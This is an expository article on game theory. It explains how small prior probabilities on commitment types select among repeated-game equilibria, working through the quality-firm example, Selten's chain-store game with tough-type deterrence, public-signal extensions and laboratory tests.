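# Salient commitment types and equilibrium selection in repeated games

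## Repeated games, commitment types and two meanings of salience

A repeated game models a long relationship in which the same basic game is played period after period and players can respond to what has happened before. Such games usually have many equilibria, which are patterns of behaviour that nobody has a reason to leave once everyone expects them. Equilibrium selection studies which of these patterns to expect. The theory of reputation does this by adding a small doubt about who the long-lived player is. She may be an ordinary player pursuing her own payoff, or a commitment type, who follows one fixed strategy whatever the payoffs. In some games, even a tiny chance of the right commitment type removes most of the equilibria. In others, the outcome depends on how likely that type is compared with other types that look the same from outside. Luo and Wolitzky (2025), in *Marginal Reputation*,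 turn this comparison into a measure of the type's salience.

### A stage game and its repetition

The basic game, called the stage game, consists of the players, the actions open to each, and the payoffs from every combination of actions. Mailath and Samuelson's (2013) survey, *Reputations in Repeated Games*, begins with a firm and a customer. The firm chooses high or low effort, and the customer buys either a customised or a standard product without first seeing the firm's choice. The firm's payoff comes first in each cell below.

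| | Customised | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| High effort | 2, 3 | 0, 2 |
| Low effort | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Low effort earns the firm one unit more than high effort, whichever product the customer buys. If the customer expects high effort with probability p, the customised product is worth 3p to her and the standard one 1 + p, so she prefers the customised product when p is above one half.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player could do better by changing only their own strategy. *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* (Myerson, 2009) describes it as a complete prediction of play that rational people could all believe and still fulfil. If the firm's game is played once, its only Nash equilibrium is low effort and the standard product, which gives each side 1. High effort and the customised product would give the firm 2 and the customer 3. But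 if the customer expected high effort and so bought the customised product, the firm would cut its effort to get 3 instead of 2.

A player's minmax payoff is the lowest payoff the other players can hold her to when she responds as well as she can. The firm can earn at most 1 from a customer who buys the standard product and at most 3 from one who buys the customised product, so its minmax payoff is 1. No equilibrium can give the firm less, since it can always earn at least 1 by choosing low effort.

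When the opponents play only once, some threats are not credible. Fudenberg, Kreps and Maskin (1990), in *Repeated Games with Long-run and Short-run Players*, give an example in which one of the opponent's actions would leave the long-run player with −2. That action always earns the opponent −1, while another would always earn him 2. An opponent with no future has no reason to choose the first action, so the long-run player's minmax payoff is 0.

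Now let the firm meet a new customer in every period, without end, and let each customer see all the firm's past effort. The firm is a long-run player: it plays in every period and values future payoffs. Each customer is a short-run player, who buys once and best responds to her current beliefs. The firm weighs the future by a discount factor δ between 0 and 1. With δ = 0.9, a payoff next period counts for 90 percent of the same payoff today, and a payoff ten periods away for about 35 percent. If the firm earns u₀ now, u₁ next period and so on, its average discounted payoff is

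(1 − δ)(u₀ + δu₁ + δ²u₂ + …).

The factor in front keeps the result on the same scale as the stage-game payoffs, so earning 2 in every period is worth exactly 2. A player is patient when δ is close to 1.

Repetition makes high effort possible. Suppose that customers buy the customised product as long as the firm has never chosen low effort, and buy the standard product forever after its first lapse. A firm that always chooses high effort earns 2. A firm that lapses today earns 3 once and 1 from then on, an average of 3(1 − δ) + δ, or 3 − 2δ. The firm therefore does not gain by lapsing if δ is at least one half. Customers have no reason to deviate either, because they buy the product that suits them best given the effort they expect.

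### The folk theorem and the selection problem

But patience also supports many other equilibria. Suppose everyone expects high effort and the customised product in even periods, low effort and the standard product in odd periods, and the bad outcome forever if the firm ever departs from this pattern. This is also an equilibrium if the firm is patient, and it gives the firm a payoff of about 1.5. One good period in ten would give about 1.1. Low effort and the standard product in every period remains an equilibrium at any discount factor, because customers who expect low effort buy the standard product, and a firm facing such customers has no reason to exert high effort.

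The general result is the folk theorem, so called because game theorists knew it before anyone had published it. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, state the classical version for long-run players: if a set of payoffs is feasible and gives every player more than her minmax payoff, some Nash equilibrium of the infinitely repeated game produces it, provided that players discount the future little enough. In the proof, players follow the actions that produce the desired payoffs, and if one of them deviates, the others hold her to her minmax payoff from then on. For a patient player, that loss outweighs any gain from a single deviation.

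When some players are short-run, they must also best respond in every period. Mailath and Samuelson report that in the firm's game, every payoff from 1 to 2 is an equilibrium payoff if the firm is patient enough. The lower bound is the minmax payoff. The upper bound follows from the reasoning of Fudenberg and colleagues about players who can see past actions but not the probabilities with which they were chosen. Customers buy the customised product only if they think high effort is at least as likely as low effort. The firm must therefore be willing to choose high effort in that period, and high effort never earns more than 2. If the firm sometimes earns 3 from low effort, its later payoffs must fall enough to cancel the gain, or it would never choose high effort.

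An analyst who knows the payoffs and knows that the firm is patient cannot say whether it will earn 1, 2 or something in between. Extra patience does not narrow the range, and neither does experience. The game that remains after any history is identical to the game at the start. Mailath and Samuelson point out that, however often the firm has worked hard, the standard theory gives customers no reason to think high effort is more likely now than on the first day. The standard model therefore does not capture the everyday idea that a firm builds a reputation by behaving well.

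### Types, priors and Bayes' rule

Reputation theory allows for that idea by assuming incomplete information, meaning that the firm knows its own type but customers do not. The rational type has the payoffs in the table and chooses its strategy to maximise the discounted average. A commitment type follows a fixed strategy, such as high effort in every period. The prior is the probabilities customers assign to the types before play begins. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 9*, defines the firm's reputation at any later date as what customers then believe about its type.

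A commitment type can be a rational player with unusual payoffs. For example, if a player earns 1 in each period in which she takes a particular action and 0 otherwise, her best strategy in the repeated game is always to take it. More generally, Weinstein and Yildiz prove in *Reputation without commitment in finitely repeated games* that any repeated game with commitment types and a fixed last period is strategically equivalent to one in which players are merely uncertain about each other's stage payoffs.

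Customers revise their beliefs by Bayes' rule. Suppose that the prior gives 1 percent to the type that always works hard and 99 percent to the rational type, and that customers expect the rational type to work hard in the first period with probability 1/11. The overall chance of high effort is then 0.01 + 0.99 × 1/11, which is 0.10. If the firm does work hard, the probability of the commitment type becomes

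0.01 / 0.10 = 0.10.

One period of unexpected effort has multiplied the firm's reputation by ten. Low effort would have permanently reduced it to zero, because the commitment type never chooses low effort.

The less customers expect high effort, the more the firm's reputation rises when they observe it. If customers had been certain that both types would work hard, the denominator would have been 1 and the reputation would have stayed at 1 percent. But those customers would already be buying the customised product, so the firm would not need a better reputation.

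### The Stackelberg payoff

The commitment payoff of a pure action (one chosen with certainty) is what the long-run player, here the firm, earns when the short-run player, here a customer, is sure of that action and responds optimally. If she has several best responses, she is assumed to choose the one that is worst for the firm. The Stackelberg strategy is the action with the highest commitment payoff, so it is the commitment the firm would most like customers to believe in. Its payoff is called the Stackelberg payoff. The name comes from Heinrich von Stackelberg's model of a market in which one firm moves first and in public.

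In the example, a known commitment to high effort leads customers to buy the customised product and earns 2, while a known commitment to low effort earns 1. High effort is therefore the Stackelberg strategy, and the Stackelberg payoff is 2. (A firm that could commit to a random mixture, with high effort slightly more likely than low, would earn nearly 2.5. The definition above leaves mixtures out.)

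In *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, Levine and Fudenberg (1989) proved that if the prior gives any positive probability to a type that always plays the Stackelberg strategy, then the long-run player's payoff in every Nash equilibrium has a lower bound that approaches the Stackelberg payoff as δ approaches 1. Once the firm is patient enough, no equilibrium is worth only 1.1 or 1.5 to it. In *Reputation*, a set of MIT lecture slides, Manea (2016) contrasts this result with the folk theorem, which holds when the game is common knowledge but fails when there is a small chance of other types.

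An obvious objection is that the analyst has chosen the type that gives the answer. Fudenberg and Maskin made this precise for long but finite games in which all the players are long-run. By varying the kind of irrational type, while keeping its probability arbitrarily small, they could recover the whole range of outcomes that the folk theorem allows. Wolitzky replies that a prior containing only one tailored type is itself special. Against short-run opponents, the Stackelberg floor still holds when the prior includes the Stackelberg type alongside many other commitment types. This seems a good answer for games like the firm's, where customers see exactly what the firm did, but it is weaker where they do not. Levine and Fudenberg had already warned that their result needs modifying when moves in the stage game are not simultaneous, because two different strategies of the long-run player may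 then look the same to observers.

### Two meanings of salience

The older meaning of salience in game theory concerns how people coordinate when they cannot communicate, and it does not involve types. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) argued that people converge on a focal point, an option that each expects the others to notice and to expect her to notice too. He tested this on an informal sample. When offered a prize for matching a partner's choice of heads or tails, 36 people chose heads and 6 chose tails. When told to meet a stranger somewhere in New York, more than half chose Grand Central Station, and nearly all of them picked noon.

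People converged even when their interests differed. In one version, player A got $3 and player B got $2 if both chose heads, the amounts were reversed if both chose tails, and neither got anything if their choices differed. Sixteen of 22 A's chose heads, and so did 15 of 22 B's, even though B's stood to gain more from tails. People converge on an option that stands out from the alternatives. On a map with one house and many crossroads, the eleven people who went to the house all met, while the four who chose crossroads went to four different ones.

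Myerson reads this as a theory of equilibrium selection. When a game has several equilibria, anything in the players' shared culture or history that draws their attention to one equilibrium can make it rational for everyone to play that equilibrium.

In reputation theory salience is a property of the prior. A type's absolute weight is its prior probability, and its relative weight is its share of the prior among a stated set of commitment types. Luo and Wolitzky call a type salient, roughly, when it has enough weight relative to the types that observers could mistake for it and would respond to differently. Their main example is deterrence, where a defender who fights whenever she detects an attack may leave the same record as one who fights half the time at random. (Their formal index runs from 0 to 1.)

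If two such types have absolute weights of 1 percent each, each has a relative weight of one half. Cutting both to 0.01 percent reduces the absolute weights a hundredfold but leaves the relative weights unchanged. A patient player can make up for a low absolute weight by surprising her opponents, as the firm did in the calculation above. This does not improve the relative weight if both types make the observed behaviour equally likely, because Bayes' rule then multiplies their probabilities by the same number, leaving their ratio unchanged.

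Both meanings are comparative, which probably explains why one word serves for both, but the mechanisms are quite different. Schelling's players know the game and lack only a reason to pick one equilibrium over another, and each has to think about what the other thinks she thinks. The reputation argument relies on learning and on the fact that a patient player can always imitate the commitment type. Wolitzky notes that the Stackelberg floor requires only that short-run players best respond to some strategy of the rational type and that the rational type best responds to them, rather than full equilibrium reasoning.

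A focal point may still explain a prior. If "always work hard" is the first fixed strategy that comes to anyone's mind, and everyone knows this, customers may well give it more probability than an intricate rule that nobody has thought of. But this is a claim about psychology and history, and it can fail, because people may all be able to picture a perfectly honest firm and still be sure that none exists. The theorems take the prior as given.

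Given a fixed prior, the focal type is the commitment type whose influence we are studying. For any particular game, we can ask which of the equilibria allowed by the folk theorem survive when the focal type has positive probability, and whether this depends on its absolute probability or its probability relative to rival types.

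## The chain store: one tough type deters entry

In the chain-store game, the focal type is an incumbent firm that fights every competitor who enters its markets. Reinhard Selten published the game in 1978 without any such type. A chain store has a branch in each of 20 towns, and each town has one potential competitor. The competitors decide in turn whether to enter. When one enters, the chain store can either share the market peacefully or fight, for example by cutting its prices. Everybody sees what happened in one town before the next competitor decides. Rosenthal (1981), in *Games of Perfect Information, Predatory Pricing and the Chain-Store Paradox*, lists the payoffs in each town:

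| | Competitor | Chain store |
|---|---|---|
| Enters, chain store shares | 2 | 2 |
| Enters, chain store fights | 0 | 0 |
| Stays out | 1 | 5 |

The chain store's total payoff is the sum of its payoffs from the 20 towns. It does best if nobody enters, but once a competitor enters a town, sharing the market there earns the store 2 and fighting earns it 0.

### Why every competitor enters

With a single town, entry followed by sharing is a Nash equilibrium. In another Nash equilibrium, the competitor stays out because the chain store would fight. The chain store loses nothing by planning to fight if the competitor stays out, but it would do better to share if the competitor entered. Game theorists usually exclude such equilibria by requiring each player's strategy to be optimal from every point in the game onward, including points that play never reaches.

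With this requirement, the 20-town game has only one solution, which can be found by backward induction. In the last town, the chain store has no later competitor to impress, so it shares. The competitor expects this and enters. In the nineteenth town, fighting would earn the chain store 2 less than sharing and could not change what happens in the twentieth, so the chain store shares again and the nineteenth competitor enters too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier town, so all 20 competitors enter and the chain store earns 40.

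Selten called the result a paradox because he thought real competitors would not behave like this. Trockel (1986), in *The Chain-Store Paradox Revisited*, supposes that the chain store fights the first seven entrants and that this keeps the next nine out. By then it has earned 9 × 5 = 45, more than it would get from all 20 towns by sharing. Yet according to the induction, the eighth competitor should ignore the seven fights. Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, trace this to common knowledge. Everyone knows that sharing is the chain store's best response, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on, so competitors are completely certain of it and no number of fights can change their belief.

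Rosenthal proposed dropping this certainty. Suppose the last competitor thinks the chain store will probably share but might not. Entry is then worth a little less to the competitor, which might stay out, so the chain store gives up a little less by fighting in the nineteenth town. If the nineteenth competitor sees this, it expects a fight with a somewhat higher probability, and the doubt grows with each step back towards the first town. Rosenthal argued that for many ways of forming these probabilities, most of the early competitors stay out, but he did not specify where the probabilities come from.

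### Adding the tough type

*Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) and Milgrom and Roberts's model both include doubt about the incumbent in the entrants' prior beliefs. Kreps and Wilson's entrants assign a small probability to the possibility that the incumbent prefers fighting to sharing the market. In Milgrom and Roberts's model, the incumbent may follow a rule of always fighting. The equilibrium is easiest to derive with this commitment type, called the tough type.

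Let k be an entrant's gain from unopposed entry and c its loss from a fight, both compared with staying out. Let v be the incumbent's gain when an entrant stays out and x its loss from fighting, both compared with sharing. (In Selten's game, k = c = 1, v = 3 and x = 2.) Assume that v is larger than x, so the incumbent gains more from deterring one entrant than it loses from one fight, and that it does not discount future payoffs. Let p be the entrants' current belief that the incumbent is tough, and let n be the number of periods left, including the current one.

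In the last period the rational incumbent shares. An entrant therefore expects (1 − p)k − pc from entering, and stays out if p exceeds

β = k / (c + k).

Now suppose that two periods are left and that p is below β. The rational incumbent cannot plan to fight for certain, because a fight would then tell the last entrant nothing. The last entrant would still enter, and the incumbent would have paid x in vain. But it cannot plan to share for certain either. In that case a fight would prove that the incumbent was tough and keep the last entrant out, so the rational incumbent would gain v for a cost of x by fighting after all. In equilibrium it must therefore mix, fighting with a probability q that leaves the last entrant exactly indifferent. By Bayes' rule, this means

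p / (p + (1 − p)q) = β.

The denominator is the overall chance of a fight, counting both types, so that chance equals p/β. The entrant with two periods left stays out if this chance exceeds β, that is, if p > β².

The argument repeats itself. With n periods left, a rational incumbent with a reputation below βⁿ⁻¹ mixes so that a fight raises its reputation exactly to βⁿ⁻¹. The overall chance of a fight is p/βⁿ⁻¹, and the entrant stays out if p is greater than βⁿ. The rational incumbent's own probability of fighting is

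q = p(1 − βⁿ⁻¹) / ((1 − p)βⁿ⁻¹).

If the chain store's reputation is already βⁿ⁻¹ or higher, it fights for certain. If it ever shares the market, everyone knows it is rational, and all the remaining entrants come in.

Entrants must also mix, because otherwise the incumbent would not be indifferent between fighting and sharing. An entrant whose belief is exactly at the cutoff stays out with probability x/v. An incumbent that fights then loses x today and gains v tomorrow with probability x/v, so its expected net gain is zero. Each side's mixing probability depends on the other side's payoffs, which is why the incumbent's q contains k and c but not v or x.

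### A hundred entrants

Take k = c = 1, v = 2, x = 1, a prior of 0.001 and 100 entrants. Then β is one half. With ten periods left, the cutoff is 1/1024, or about 0.00098, just below the prior. With nine left, it is 1/512, or about 0.00195, above the prior. The first 91 entrants therefore stay out. Each thinks the incumbent is almost certainly rational, but a rational incumbent would probably fight too. It would fight for certain in the first 90 periods, and in the 91st the overall chance of a fight would be 0.512.

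Nobody learns anything during those 91 periods, since the incumbent has no entry to respond to. The 92nd entrant enters, expecting a fight with probability 0.256. If the incumbent does fight, its reputation rises from 0.001 to 1/256. The next entrant is then indifferent and stays out half the time. If that entrant enters, the chance of a fight is one half, and a second fight raises the reputation to 1/128.

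The rational incumbent earns 2 in each of the first 91 periods and, on average, nothing after that, for a total of 182. With a prior of zero, it would earn nothing. If the prior is one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the first 81 entrants still stay out, only ten fewer than before, because β²⁰ is slightly less than one in a million. Wolitzky states the general result that entry can occur only in a final stretch whose length does not depend on the length of the game. For any positive prior, the incumbent's average payoff therefore approaches its Stackelberg payoff, v, as the game gets longer.

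### What the result depends on

The derivation assumed that players act optimally at every point in the game, given beliefs that follow Bayes' rule whenever it applies. Kreps and Wilson formalize this requirement as sequential equilibrium. It excludes the empty threats described above, but it does not guarantee a unique path of play in their model, where the tough incumbent chooses its actions. For example, when two periods are left, β is one half and the prior on toughness is two thirds, there is a sequential equilibrium in which both kinds of incumbent share in the first period because the last entrant would take a fight as a sign of weakness. Kreps and Wilson dismiss this equilibrium as not very sensible and restrict attention to "plausible" beliefs, under which fighting never makes an incumbent look weaker. The path of play is then unique except when the prior falls exactly on a cutoff.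 This restriction is unnecessary if the tough incumbent is a commitment type that always fights, because fighting then cannot be a sign of weakness.

Kreps and Wilson show that discounting changes only the entrants' mixing, not the cutoffs, if the discount factor is greater than x/v, which is one half in the example. If it is below x/(v + x), or one third in the example, the rational incumbent shares at the first entry, because even deterring everyone forever would not make up for the loss from one fight.

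The choice of commitment type matters much more. Wolitzky points out that a small chance of an incumbent that always shares would not change Selten's outcome. When both types are in the prior, as in Milgrom and Roberts's model, the tough type still deters entry. The sharing type could tempt an early entrant if it were likely enough, but a single fight would rule it out, however likely it was relative to the tough type. Rival types are easy to rule out here because the entrants see every response and the two types respond differently.

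Kreps and Wilson credit Milgrom with the observation that an incumbent can deter entry even if every entrant knows it is rational, provided that the entrants are unsure whether the others know this. The incumbent may then fight one entrant to protect its reputation with the others, and an entrant who foresees this stays out.

### Public news about the incumbent

The entrants in these models learn about the incumbent only from its responses to entry. In practice, they might also read about its finances or management. *Entry Deterrence with Public Signals* (Dilmé and Kolb, 2026) adds a public signal about the incumbent's type at the end of every period. It otherwise keeps the finite game with a tough type that always fights.

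The equilibrium has two cutoffs in each period. At or above the incumbent's cutoff, a rational incumbent fights for certain. Below it, the incumbent mixes so that a fight raises its reputation exactly to the cutoff, where the expected value of future deterrence equals the cost of fighting. The entrant's cutoff is β times the incumbent's, and the entrant stays out if the incumbent's reputation is above it. Without news, the cutoffs are the standard βⁿ⁻¹ and βⁿ. With news, both cutoffs still rise as the end approaches, but they need not approach zero as the number of remaining periods grows.

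The reason is how long the effect of a fight lasts. Suppose the incumbent's reputation is very low and an entrant comes in. A fight can raise the reputation to the incumbent's cutoff, which is 1/β times the entrant's, or twice as high when β is one half. If the incumbent is rational, the news tends to be evidence of this and gradually lowers its reputation. Once the reputation has fallen to the entrant's cutoff, entry resumes and the incumbent can expect nothing more from the rest of the game. A fight therefore gives the incumbent v per period until entry resumes.

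Dilmé and Kolb prove that the expected discounted value of those periods is the highest cost of fighting at which full deterrence is possible. If the cost of fighting, x, is at or below this threshold, the entrant's cutoff in any given early period falls to zero as the game gets longer, so any positive prior deters entry in that period once the game is long enough. If x is above the threshold, the cutoff stays positive. A prior below that cutoff fails to deter the first entrant however long the game is, so the tough type's absolute weight matters again. The expected share of periods in which a rational incumbent faces entry approaches one as the game gets longer.

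Patience raises the threshold, but only up to a point. Let τ be the first period in which the news has used up the margin. As the discount factor approaches 1, the threshold approaches

v(E[τ] − 1),

where E[τ] is the expected value of τ when the incumbent is rational. This is finite because the news drags the reputation down at a steady average rate. Without news, a fight could protect a very patient incumbent for an enormous number of periods. With news, the protection ends after a while and patience cannot extend it.

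Suppose that k equals c and that the signal is normally distributed with standard deviation 1.5 and mean 1 if the incumbent is tough or 0 if it is rational. When the incumbent is rational, the log odds that it is tough fall by 2/9 per period on average. They must fall by log 2, or about 0.69, to reach the cutoff, which takes about 3.1 periods at that rate. The last signal may carry the odds past the cutoff, which can lengthen the expected time to at most 5.9 periods. For a very patient incumbent, the threshold therefore lies between about 2.1v and 4.9v. Dilmé and Kolb's example has this signal with v = 1 and x = 5, which is above the threshold, so deterrence is only partial. The earlier incumbent facing 100 entrants, with v = 2 and x = 1, would be well below the threshold if it were very patient, so the same signal would not stop it from deterring entry in a long enough game.

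Selten's result and that of Kreps and Wilson are the two extremes of this model. As the signals become perfectly revealing, the entrant's cutoff in a long game approaches β, the cutoff for a single period, and an incumbent with a small reputation faces entry from the start. When the signals are uninformative enough, full deterrence returns. Between the extremes, more informative signals do not always reduce deterrence. Dilmé and Kolb show that an impatient incumbent can gain from a more informative signal if the extra detail makes it less likely that bad news leads to entry in the next period.

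Dilmé and Kolb's negative result depends partly on the fixed last period. They note that if the same sequential game had no end, it would have an equilibrium with full deterrence whatever the signals, as long as permanent deterrence was worth more than one fight. The result therefore applies to long games that players know will end, and it does not rule out deterrence in relationships without a known last period.

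### Laboratory tests

Finite games of this kind are easy to run with paid subjects. Camerer and Weigelt (1988), in *Experimental Tests of a Sequential Equilibrium Reputation Model*, used a lending game with eight periods. In each period a lender decided whether to lend, and the borrower then chose whether to repay or renege. Most borrowers earned more by reneging, but with a small probability set by the experimenters, a borrower earned more by repaying. This honest borrower has the same role as the tough incumbent. In the sequential equilibrium, ordinary borrowers repay in the early periods to look honest, and renege more and more often towards the end.

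After subjects had played the eight-period game many times, they behaved roughly like this, except that borrowers paid back more often and for longer than they should have. Camerer and Weigelt found that this would be rational if lenders thought the probability that a borrower preferred to pay back was 0.17 higher than the experimenters had set. They called this difference a "homemade" prior, since the subjects had brought it with them. A prior of that size makes a large difference in a short game. With eight entrants and β equal to one half, a prior of 0.001 on the tough type would deter nobody, while a prior of 0.17 would keep out the first six.

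The chain-store game itself gave similar evidence. In *On the Existence of Predatory Pricing*, Jung, Kagel and Levin (1994) had one monopolist face a series of different entrants over eight periods. Monopolists who would have earned more in a single period by sharing often fought all the early entrants, whether or not the experimenters had included monopolists with a dominant strategy of fighting. This behavior is consistent with subjects suspecting one another of toughness without any prompting, but does not show that they did. The details fitted less well, and the paper rejects a number of Kreps and Wilson's predictions.

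A homemade prior is also a flexible explanation, because the experimenter estimates it from the behaviour it is meant to explain. It becomes more convincing if the same number works in another experiment. Ochs and Neral (1992), in *The Sequential Equilibrium Theory of Reputation Building*, got much the same results as Camerer and Weigelt when they used the same parameters, but the homemade prior implied by their own data was inconsistent with the earlier estimate. When Ochs and Neral changed the borrowers' payoffs, subjects responded systematically but in a direction the theory did not predict, and no homemade prior of Camerer and Weigelt's kind could explain the change. This is a serious problem for the exact equilibrium, in which payoffs affect behaviour indirectly, through the need to keep the other side indifferent. It is less of a problem for the broader idea that people build reputations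 early and use them up near the end, which the subjects in the lending game did.

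## The quality firm: any positive prior is enough when actions are seen

The chain-store game can be solved by working backwards from the last entrant. The firm that sells customised and standard products faces an endless series of customers, so its game can't be solved this way, and it has many equilibria even when customers are unsure of the firm's type. Levine and Fudenberg calculated what the rational firm would earn by imitating the commitment type, without trying to find the equilibria, since no equilibrium can give the firm less than that.

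As before, high effort earns the firm 2 with the customised product and 0 with the standard one, while low effort earns it 3 and 1 respectively. Customers see all past effort, whatever earlier customers bought. Suppose the prior gives probability 0.001 to a commitment type that always chooses high effort and 0.999 to the rational type.

### Counting the sceptical customers

Take any Nash equilibrium, and suppose that the rational firm abandons its equilibrium strategy and chooses high effort in every period. Customers do not know this. They see an unbroken record of high effort and interpret it using the equilibrium strategies. Let μ be their current belief in the commitment type, and let π be the probability they give to high effort in this period, counting both types. The commitment type is certain to choose high effort, so once customers have seen it, Bayes' rule changes their belief to

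μ / π.

The updated belief is never lower than μ, because π is at most 1. A customer buys the standard product only if π is at most one half, and in that case the belief at least doubles. Nine doublings take it from 0.001 to 0.512, and a tenth would take it above 1, which is impossible. A firm that always works hard therefore meets at most nine customers who buy the standard product.

The firm earns 0 from each of those nine customers and 2 from everyone else. The nine could come at any time, but with discounting they cost the firm most if they come first. Always working hard therefore earns at least

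2δ⁹,

which is about 1.83 when δ = 0.99. In a Nash equilibrium the firm cannot gain by changing its strategy, so every Nash equilibrium gives it at least 1.83.

In this proof, the commitment type also ensures that an unbroken record of high effort has positive probability, since that type always exerts high effort. This matters because Nash equilibrium requires customers to best respond only after histories that have positive probability. If the prior were zero, an equilibrium could include any customer response to an unbroken record that nobody expected.

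As Wolitzky points out, customers learn only that the firm will keep taking the same action. They need not come to believe that it is the commitment type.

The bound of 1.83 is exact, because one equilibrium gives the firm this payoff. In each of the first nine periods, the rational firm mixes so that customers expect high effort with probability one half. They are then indifferent and buy the standard product. If the firm chooses high effort in all nine periods, both types work hard from then on and customers buy the customised product. Any later lapse leads to low effort and the standard product forever. If the firm chooses low effort during the first nine periods, everyone learns that it is rational, and play moves to a complete-information equilibrium that gives the firm exactly what it would have earned by continuing to work hard. (After low effort in the first period, that equilibrium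 must be worth about 1.84.) The firm is therefore willing to mix in each of the nine periods.

The bound depends on the prior and on the firm's patience:

| Prior on the commitment type | Most standard purchases | Bound at δ = 0.9 | Bound at δ = 0.99 | Bound at δ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One in a thousand | 9 | 0.77 | 1.83 | 1.98 |
| One in a million | 19 | 0.27 | 1.65 | 1.96 |
| One in a billion | 29 | 0.09 | 1.49 | 1.94 |

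At δ = 0.9 the bounds are uninformative because they are below the firm's minmax payoff of 1. With a prior of one in a thousand, the bound passes 1 when δ is about 0.926. Making the commitment type a thousand times less likely adds only ten sceptical customers, because the count grows logarithmically as the prior shrinks. For any fixed δ, the bound still falls to zero as the prior does. But Wolitzky notes that the prior can be much smaller than 1 − δ without lowering the bound much. In the bottom right cell, the prior is a million times smaller than 1 − δ, and the firm is still guaranteed 1.94.

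### The general theorem

The same argument works for any finite stage game in which the players move simultaneously and everyone sees past actions. Let a* be the Stackelberg action, u* the Stackelberg payoff, m the lowest payoff that a* can bring in a single period, and μ* the prior probability of a type that always plays a*. In the form that Manea gives, the theorem provides a number κ such that the rational long-run player's equilibrium payoff is at least

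δ^κ u* + (1 − δ^κ) m.

Because κ depends on μ* and the stage game but not on δ, the bound approaches u* as δ approaches 1. In the firm's game, u* is 2, m is 0 and κ is 9.

In the general case, a threshold q replaces the customer's threshold of one half. Because the short-run player has finitely many actions, there is some q below 1 such that, whenever she assigns a* probability at least q, her best responses are also best responses to a*. Each time she assigns a* a probability below q and then sees a* played, her belief in the commitment type rises by a factor of more than 1/q. This can happen at most log μ* / log q times.

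More demanding customers take longer to convince. If the government paid customers 0.6 for buying the standard product, they would buy the customised one only when they thought high effort more than 80 percent likely. Each surprise might then multiply the belief by as little as 1.25. With a prior of 0.001, up to 30 customers, rather than nine, could buy the standard product. The bound at δ = 0.99 would fall to 1.48, although at δ = 0.999 it would still be 1.94.

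Fudenberg and colleagues report that if the prior leaves out the Stackelberg type but includes types committed to other pure actions, a patient player can still be sure of the best commitment payoff among those actions. In the firm's game, a type that always chooses low effort would guarantee the firm only 1, which it can get anyway.

The proof also needs later customers to see the firm's effort even when sceptical customers buy the standard product. If they could see effort only when somebody had bought the customised product, a firm that worked hard for buyers of the standard one would be wasting its effort, because its record would look the same as if it had shirked.

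Patience helps only if the relationship lasts long enough. *Reputation in the Shadow of Exit* (2024) points out that players' actions can end the game early, for example when a successful attack on a currency topples the central bank. The game may then end before the sceptical periods have passed. Suppose every sale of the standard product carried a 20 percent chance of closing the firm for good. The firm would then have only about a 13 percent chance of surviving nine such sales, so always working hard could be a poor strategy however patient the firm was.

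### Which equilibria disappear

Complete information allows payoffs from 1 to 2. With a prior of 0.001 and δ = 0.99, the bound rules out those below 1.83.

The simplest equilibrium to rule out is the one with low effort and the standard product in every period. If customers expected this from the rational firm, one period of high effort would convince them that the firm was the commitment type. The firm could lose 1 in the first period by working hard and then earn 2 in every later period, which would raise its average payoff from 1 to 1.98.

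The equilibrium that alternates between good and bad periods, worth about 1.5, fails for the same reason. Customers learn nothing in the good periods, because both types work hard then. But if the firm also works hard in the first bad period, customers conclude that it is the commitment type. Their best response is then to buy the customised product, and the firm earns 2 in every later period. With complete information, customers could instead punish the extra effort by buying the standard product forever. They can still punish low effort, because only the rational type ever chooses it, so the equilibrium in which they trust the firm until its first lapse survives and gives the firm 2.

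The commitment type can also create good outcomes that complete information rules out. Mailath and Samuelson note that if the game has a known last period and everyone knows that the firm is rational, then in the unique subgame perfect equilibrium the firm exerts low effort and customers buy the standard product in every period. If the prior includes the commitment type, the counting argument also works in the finite game. Over 100 periods without discounting, a firm that always works hard earns 2 from at least 91 customers, an average of at least 1.82 per period.

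### Why other commitment types do not matter

So far the prior has included only one commitment type, but the theorem holds for any prior over the other types as long as the Stackelberg type still has probability μ*. In the proof, π is the total probability of high effort across all types, and the belief in the Stackelberg type can still double at most nine times.

Suppose a rival type works hard for 50 periods and then shirks forever. Its prior is 0.1, a hundred times that of the Stackelberg type, which always works hard, and customers expect the rational firm to shirk from the start. The first customer gives high effort a probability of 0.101 and buys the standard product. If the firm works hard, customers rule out the rational type and put 99 percent on the rival and 1 percent on the Stackelberg type. Both remaining types work hard for the next 49 periods, so every customer buys the customised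 product. In period 51 the customer expects the rival to shirk and buys the standard product. If the firm works hard again, customers rule out the rival too. Although the rival is a hundred times as likely as the Stackelberg type for all 50 periods, it adds only one more customer who buys the standard product.

Two types call for different responses from today's customer only if they would exert different effort today, and in that case today's effort tells them apart. Even if the prior included hundreds of rival types that lapse at different dates, the firm would still meet at most nine sceptical customers. The bound therefore depends on the absolute weight of the Stackelberg type, not its relative weight. Relative weight matters when two types can leave the same record but call for different responses, the situation that Luo and Wolitzky's salience index describes.

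Additional types can, however, raise the firm's guaranteed payoff. Fudenberg and colleagues give an example in which the long-run player can get at most 2 under complete information. If her opponents think she may be a type that mixes evenly between her two actions, her payoff approaches 3 as she becomes patient. In the firm's game, a type that works hard slightly more than half the time would similarly guarantee a patient firm nearly 2.5. The proof is harder because customers see the effort a mixing type chooses but not the probabilities it uses.

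### Dropping the assumption of equilibrium

The counting proof works even if customers are wrong about the rational firm's strategy. Watson (1993), in *A ‘Reputation’ Refinement without Equilibrium*, obtained the result without assuming equilibrium, and Battigalli and Watson (1997) examined what happens when customers' beliefs differ.

The argument takes two rounds of deletion. The first removes any customer behaviour that is not a best response to some strategy of the rational firm, given the prior on the commitment type. If the firm always works hard, at most nine customers buy the standard product under any behaviour that survives. The second round removes any strategy of the firm that is not a best response to some surviving customer behaviour. Always working hard earns at least 1.83 against every surviving behaviour, so a strategy that earns less against one of them cannot be a best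 response to it. Nash equilibrium also requires the customers' conjecture to be correct, but the bound holds without this.

For example, suppose all customers believe that a rational firm never works hard. The firm works hard from the beginning, the first customer buys the standard product, and every later customer believes the firm is the commitment type. The firm earns 1.98, which is more than the bound, even though this is not a Nash equilibrium. The customers are wrong about how a rational firm behaves.

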